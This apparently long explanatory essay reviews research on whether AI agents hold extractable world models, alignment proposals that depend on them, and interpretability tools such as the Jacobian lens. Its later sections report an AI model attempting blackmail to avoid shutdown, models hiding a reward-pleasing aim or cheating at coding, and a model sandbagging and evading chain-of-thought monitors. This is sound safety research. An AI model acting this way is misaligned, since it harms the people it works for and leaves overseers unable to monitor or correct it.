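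The trained model tended to confuse boards that have the same legal next moves. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations. Those representations are still distinct enough to identify each intersection, so a model that tends to confuse two states may still represent them separately. Othello training also helped in another of the 2025 tests, in which models learned to judge which player had more discs. The Othello transformer was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights.

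There is also evidence that transformers can represent uncertainty about a hidden state. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) describes transformers trained on the output of processes with hidden states. With three hidden states, an ideal observer's belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible histories formed a fractal, and a linear projection of a transformer's activations reproduced it closely.

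But next-token training doesn't guarantee such belief states, as Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. A transformer can always look back at earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to keep a complete summary of them. In the bus card example, it doesn't need to record whether one or two rides are left as long as the same tokens are legal in both cases, because it can recount the rides when the difference matters.

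To encourage a complete summary, Teoh and colleagues train a second, small network to predict the transformer's next internal state from its present internal state and the next token. They prove that if these predictions and the next-token predictions are perfect, the transformer's internal state is a belief state, because one could run the small network forward to get every later prediction from the present state alone. This is close to the definition of a structural model. They report that the method improves performance on tests of world modelling and planning.

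### Orbits without Newton's law

In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true values for our solar system, but its force predictions were poor. In a larger experiment, they searched for formulas that fitted the transformer's force predictions on five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's law, under which force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a simple comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

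In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this failure to how Vafa and colleagues tokenized the transformer's data. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. Tokens for neighbouring intervals began training with unrelated representations, and the trained model's representations reflected the intervals' order only roughly. Liu and colleagues argue that a model that can't work out distances accurately is unlikely to work out forces.

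When Liu and colleagues trained transformers on continuous coordinates with some noise, the models learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. The researchers report that the models represented Newtonian forces only when their input was also limited to the immediate past. Newton's law gives the next position from the last two if they are close together in time, but fitting an ellipse requires a longer record.

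Both methods can predict an undisturbed orbit, so accurate predictions don't select one over the other. Forces matter when something disturbs the orbit, such as a rocket engine or a second large planet, but the original training data included no such disturbances. As with value equivalence, the task didn't require the part of the model that the researchers later looked for.

### Larger language models

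The evidence from large language models is thinner. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave several of them puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a unique answer. But it scored only 0.21 for compression, meaning that when two sets of clues had the same implications, it usually judged at least one of five further statements differently after one set than after the other. A model that was consistent on 73% of statements would score about the same if its errors were independent.

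The 2025 study gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, without identifying those numbers as forces. The masses are constant within each solar system, so a model that recognized the inverse-square law could have calculated all the other values from a single example. Most of the predictions were poor. Both trials were small, and newer models have since replaced those tested.

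More recent work often trains language models explicitly to predict their environments. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained models with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters to predict what a terminal, website or phone will display after an agent's action, and reports that this training also improved agents on seven benchmarks. Zhu notes that ordinary text can teach some of the same things, because it describes many actions and their consequences. But the gains suggest that after their usual training, the agents either had an incomplete model of their environments or didn't use their model well.

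### Why the theorems survive

None of these results contradicts a necessity theorem, because the models with incoherent behaviour don't meet the theorems' conditions. In Manhattan, each turn has a definite result, so every transition probability is 0 or 1 and the error bound in Richens and colleagues' goal theorem is zero. Any navigator that met the theorem's limit on failure would therefore reveal the whole street map through its choices. But a navigator that always takes its most likely turn either achieves a goal or fails completely, so failing at one goal makes its failure rate 1, for which the theorem guarantees nothing.

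A high share of valid ordinary routes also does not limit the regret on other tasks. For example, a table with the best route for each of the 21 million ordered pairs of intersections has no regret on undisturbed rides. Most of the map can be read off the table, because a street normally appears as the one-turn route between its two ends. But the table doesn't use this map, and after a single detour it has no entry for what to do next. The model trained on shortest routes failed in much the same way. Its regret on routes was about 1% without detours and 92% when each turn had a 10% chance of a detour.

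A detour changes the taxi's position but not the streets, so a street closure would be a better parallel to structural stability. Detours are still a demanding test because the model isn't given its position. It has to calculate its new position from the directions alone, which requires information about how the streets connect. A driver who could see the available turns and had a compass pointing to the destination could often recover without a map.

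The compression test goes beyond what the theorems require, because only an agent with minimal memory has to merge histories that lead to the same state. A taxi could take a legal turn after one history but not after another, and still reach its destination both times.

### Evidence that would count against their relevance

Experiments could show that the theorems have little to do with real AI systems, though they can't refute the proofs. The most damaging result would be an agent that reliably achieves long and varied goals, including after forced detours, even though the world model recovered from its choices is badly wrong. That would mean agents can be competent enough for practical purposes without coming close to meeting the theorems' conditions.

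Even with a 50% chance of a detour at each turn, 97% of the random-walk taxi model's routes were valid, yet its reconstructed map was impossible. This makes it look like a candidate, but the reconstruction treated the model's errors as streets. Nobody has shown that Richens and colleagues' recovery method would produce a similarly bad map, and Beckmann and colleagues' evidence from the activations suggests that it might not.

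A different negative result would matter more to interpretability researchers. They might recover accurate models from many capable agents' choices, but find that editing the agents' internal representations never changes their behaviour the way a change in the world would. The theorems would then be correct about what the policies encode, but of little help in finding a world model inside the network.

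## Alignment proposals that need an extractable world model

Several proposals for making AI systems safe depend on extracting a world model from a trained system, or on building a system whose world model people can read. Each proposal needs some or all of the following:

- Existence: the system contains an accurate model of the relevant part of the world.
- Location: researchers can find the model or have a procedure for getting at it.
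- Translation: they can express its contents in human concepts.
- Use: the system's behaviour depends on that model.

### How the proposals work

Suppose a trained model predicts what a building's thermometer will read under each heating plan, and people choose the plan with the best predicted readings. One plan puts a heat lamp beside the thermometer, so it would read 20 degrees even in a cold room. The model needs information about the lamp to predict that reading, but the reading is the same as for a warm room. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a short LessWrong introduction, describes the general problem as training such a model to report what it "knows" about events its sensors don't show.

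*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers training a second network, the reporter, to translate the model's internal representations into answers to questions such as "Is the room warm?" Developers can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. In those cases, a reporter that translates the model's information about the room may give the same answers as one that predicts what a person would conclude from the thermometer. The two reporters disagree in the heat lamp case, but if nobody can label such cases, training doesn't favor the honest one.

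Asking a language model directly doesn't solve this either, because it may produce the most probable text even if that text contradicts its other outputs. *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge* gives the extreme example of an AI system that claims, in Danish, that it doesn't speak Danish.

In *microscope AI*, researchers train a predictive model on a large body of data, inspect what it has learned, and use the findings to make decisions themselves instead of deploying an agent. Evan Hubinger describes the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). In his account, Olah, an interpretability researcher, contrasts Google Translate, which is useful for its output, with an interface that would give people access to all the linguistic knowledge inside it. Olah thinks microscopes are unlikely to compete with agents, though a group with a large lead might be able to rely on them for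 some time.

John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes changing an agent's goal by editing its internal search process. Researchers would find that process and the agent's internal concept of what they want it to pursue, such as the user's intention, then set the search to pursue that concept. Wentworth assumes that the agent's concepts resemble human ones and that its search can accept a new target. He acknowledges that people would still have to choose the right target, and he doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

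Commenters on Wentworth's proposal doubt that a search would still work well after its goal was changed. A chess program's search depends on heuristics for winning, and most of them would be useless if the goal became keeping as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replies that some heuristics serve many goals, as straight-line distance does for any destination in a maze.

Retargeting would also fail if the agent had no concept of the new target. For example, the corridor robot could not be retargeted to a goal about colour, because its five-state model does not represent colour. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* describes a milder version of this problem, in which the agent has a concept of what people care about but the concept is very fuzzy.

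In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed *guaranteed safe AI*, in which a verifier checks a system against a world model and a formal specification of acceptable outcomes. The verifier might prove that a heating controller keeps a room between 18 and 22 degrees for every heater strength that the world model allows. How well the proof applies to the real room depends on the model's accuracy, and the proof doesn't cover a heat lamp that the model leaves out.

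In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed *Scientist AI*, a non-agentic system that would form theories to explain its data and use them to answer questions, with an estimate of its uncertainty. People would design the system around its world model instead of extracting the model from an agent.

| Proposal | Existence | Location | Translation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Needed | The reporter has to find it | Needed | Needed, so that the answers reflect what the predictions depend on |
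| Microscope AI | Needed | Needed | Needed | Not needed, because people act on the findings |
| Retargeting the search | Needed | Needed for the concept and the search | Needed for the target | Needed |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Needed, from any source | Needed only if the model comes from a trained system | Needed for the specification | Not needed, because the verifier uses the model |
| Scientist AI | Part of the design | Part of the design | Needed for questions and answers | Needed, so that answers follow from the theories |

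### What the necessity theorems support

The theorems mainly support existence. Richens and colleagues make the strongest claim for their relevance to safety. They expect that agents trained without explicit models may become capable in environments that people can't model accurately themselves, which would be a serious obstacle to verifying the agents' plans. Their theorem, they argue, points to a solution, because it guarantees that one can extract an accurate world model from any sufficiently capable agent. The guarantee also gets stronger as agents become better at long tasks, where they expect problems such as reward hacking to matter more. (Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted.)

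The theorem's method recovers the world model from the agent's choices alone, so an outside auditor could use it without access to the network's weights. Researchers also wouldn't have to adapt the method when the network changes, whereas they may have to retrain a probe. But the method doesn't locate the model within the network.

Translation is partly built into the method, because the researcher asks about goals in terms of states that already have names. The recovered model gives the probability that a push opens the door, without the researcher having to work out which internal representation stands for "door". But this works only for things the researcher can already describe. A microscope is most valuable when the network has found a pattern that nobody has named, and questions about named states can't reveal such a pattern.

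The theorems don't establish that an agent uses the world model extracted from it, so they help guaranteed safe AI more than they help retargeting. A verifier can use an accurate model wherever it comes from, but retargeting fails if the agent acts on something else.

The theorems also weaken the objection that microscope AI and Scientist AI require building an explicit world model, which is extra work that developers of agents can avoid. If general agents have to learn the same information anyway, their developers can't avoid all of that work. Agents may still be more useful commercially because they act without waiting for people. As Richens and colleagues point out, an accurate world model is enough to work out good policies for any well-defined objective. Someone could therefore turn a non-agentic model into an agent by adding a planner.

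### The limits of questioning a policy

The recovery method interprets each choice as an attempt to achieve the stated goal. Suppose switching on the heat lamp makes the thermometer read 20 degrees 90% of the time but warms the room only 10% of the time. A researcher gives the agent either-or goals about whether the number of times the room will be warm in 50 tries falls above or below a threshold. If the agent has learned in training to treat "the room is warm" as "the thermometer reads 20", it will switch its bet at a threshold of 45 instead of 5, and the researcher will wrongly infer that the lamp warms the room with probability 0.9.

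This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agent fails badly at the goals as the researcher meant them. But the researcher can discover the failure only by checking the room, and eliciting latent knowledge is meant for cases where people can't check. The method therefore assumes much of the knowledge the reporter was supposed to provide.

An agent could also choose badly on purpose. If it recognizes the questions as a test, it could answer all of them as though the door opened on 60% of pushes, and the recovered model would be consistent but false. The researcher could let the agent carry out its 50 pushes and count the results, but those results would estimate the probability directly, without the agent's answers. Checking a random sample of the answers would take less work, provided the agent couldn't predict which ones the researcher would check.

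Even with a cooperative agent, the method recovers the environment's dynamics and not necessarily the agent's beliefs. Richens and colleagues say they don't aim to recover the subjective model the agent uses to generate its actions, and that doing so would take further assumptions about its consistency. This matters for predicting an agent's mistakes. An agent might answer the either-or questions from one set of stored information and choose its ordinary actions from another, less accurate set, in which case the recovered model would describe the door correctly even though the agent misjudged it.

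Small errors in a recovered model can also seriously mislead a verifier. If each step of a plan succeeds with probability 0.97, a model with an error of 0.03, about the lowest average error in the experiment by Richens and colleagues, could assign every step a probability of 1. A verifier would then approve a ten-step plan that succeeds only 74% of the time. The recovered model may also omit rare events, because a capable agent needn't model them. A lift that jams on one ride in a thousand has a 63% chance of jamming at least once in a thousand rides, even if its chance of jamming in the recovered model is zero.

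The last difficulty is scale. The experiment used 20 states, but an environment with 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion. If each of five actions could have five known results in every state, six questions per transition would come to about 160 billion. Researchers could ask far fewer if each variable depended on only a few others, but they would need to know or discover which ones. Richens and colleagues leave scalable methods to future work.

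### Reading concepts from large language models

Interpretability research starts from the network's activations, so it can directly address the location and use of a world model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduce the Jacobian lens, a technique meant to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. They apply it mainly to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

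At each token, a transformer keeps a long vector of activations that successive layers read and update. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be this vector at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The researchers measure how a small change to it would affect the final layer at the same token and every later one, $t'$, and average the result over 1,000 varied prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

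Multiplying an activation vector by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation would tend to make the model produce across many contexts. Averaging over contexts separates a general readiness to mention a concept from the use of that concept in one sentence.

When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" scored highly just before the answer. They replaced the soccer component of the activations with an equally large rugby component, and the model answered "Rugby". In a broader test, they divided the model's representations of many concepts into the part that the lens captures and the rest. The captured part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, but replacing it with another concept's captured part put that concept among the model's five most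 likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

The model also uses these representations in some kinds of reasoning. Removing the strongest ones reduced its accuracy on two-step reasoning questions, at the extreme to almost zero, but had little effect on multiple-choice questions or on judging whether a text was positive or negative. Anthropic says the model still interacted normally but lost its higher-order cognitive functions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the technique on an open model.

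This is good evidence of location, translation and use for some concepts, but a list of concepts is not a world model. As Gurnee and colleagues explain, a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. It also doesn't show what the model would predict if the spider lost a leg. By contrast, the recovery method of Richens and colleagues gives probabilities but no location.

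The lens also misses much of what happens in the network. The representations it finds account for at most 10% of the total variation in the activations. It works best for concepts with a single-token name, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and the researchers can't make sense of some readouts. Other techniques produce whole sentences about an activation. One, for example, trains a network to answer questions about the activation, much like the reporter that Christiano and colleagues describe. Gurnee and colleagues note that such techniques can express relationships between concepts, but need more computation and may produce descriptions with no basis in the activations.

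### Tests on misaligned behaviour

In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had access to a company's emails. It learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. The lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail" as the model read about the affair, before it had written anything. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional".

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the model's representations of words that suggest an artificial situation. The model wrote that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0. It still refused in most runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so its good behaviour didn't depend entirely on recognizing the test.

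They also examined a model that other researchers had trained to please the flawed reward models used in training and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens on all kinds of prompts, even a multiplication question, and never in a comparison model without the hidden aim. But the investigators already knew the aim. Someone who didn't would have to notice two words in a long list and work out that they explain the model's habit of adding chocolate to recipes.

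A third case shows how hard it is to infer an intention from a word. Researchers trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat at coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning, during which it learned to cheat. After the first stage, the lens already showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" on ordinary coding prompts. At that point, the words could have reflected the subject of the documents as easily as a plan to deceive. Later safety training made the words less frequent, but the model still misbehaved on longer coding tasks.

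### Less informative chains of thought

Developers now rely heavily on a simpler source of information, the *chain of thought*, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that monitoring this text is less effective than it was for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks.

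These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. The company also found no sign that the model hides messages in unrelated text, and reports that Astra respects safety restrictions more often than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but fewer flags can mean either better behaviour or behaviour that is harder to detect.

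OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought. Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack.

The Jacobian lens might become a partial substitute for reading a model's written reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing the representations it identifies harmed Claude's arithmetic much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. They interpret this as the model storing in its text what it would otherwise have to hold internally. If so, the two methods complement each other, because written reasoning is most informative on problems too long to solve internally and the lens is most useful when the model writes little. OpenAI similarly suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need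 less reasoning.

### Is partial extraction useful?

An auditor can find a problem without extracting a complete world model. In Hubinger's account, Olah mainly hopes that interpretability will let developers inspect a system before deploying it and retrain it if it has learned something dangerous. The blackmail test shows how a partial readout could help. The model made no blackmail attempts in 180 runs, which would suggest a true rate below about 2% if the runs were independent. When its representations of an artificial situation were removed, the rate was 7%. An evaluator who looked only at the original behaviour would have been too confident about how the model would act in situations it represented as real.

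Partial information can also support other safety methods. One commenter on Wentworth's proposal gives the example of a debate between two AI systems, in which one could point out that the other's activations represent pathogen synthesis. Retargeting can't use partial information this way because it needs the right concept and control over the whole search.

A list of suggestive words is easy to misread. In one case Gurnee and colleagues describe, "fake" and "fraud" appeared because the model had correctly identified some search results as an attempt to manipulate it. "Fictional" appeared when the model was playing a character. Telling the model to ignore a concept made the concept more likely to appear than not mentioning it, so a model trying to avoid deception might look much like one planning it.

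A reassuring readout may be even more misleading. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour could become automatic and bypass the representations the lens detects. Developers could also spoil the readout by training against it. Hubinger quotes a warning from Olah and colleagues that rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks in an interpretability tool may teach it to fool the people using the tool.

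Training that changes the readout doesn't always have this effect. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work with a question. In a test where an agent had invented a software bug and then had to report its progress, the model's dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody asked it to reflect. Words such as "honestly" became more common in the lens, and removing their representations raised the score to 0.22, so the new representations caused most of the improvement. But the researchers trained the model on what it wrote and didn't reward it for the readout itself.

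Developers would need to know how often the technique misses problems before they could rely on a readout that shows none. Olah's team at OpenAI used an "auditing game" in which one researcher secretly alters a network and another tries to identify the change using only interpretability tools. The share of alterations the second researcher misses provides an estimate of the miss rate, but only for the kinds of problem the first researcher thought to introduce.
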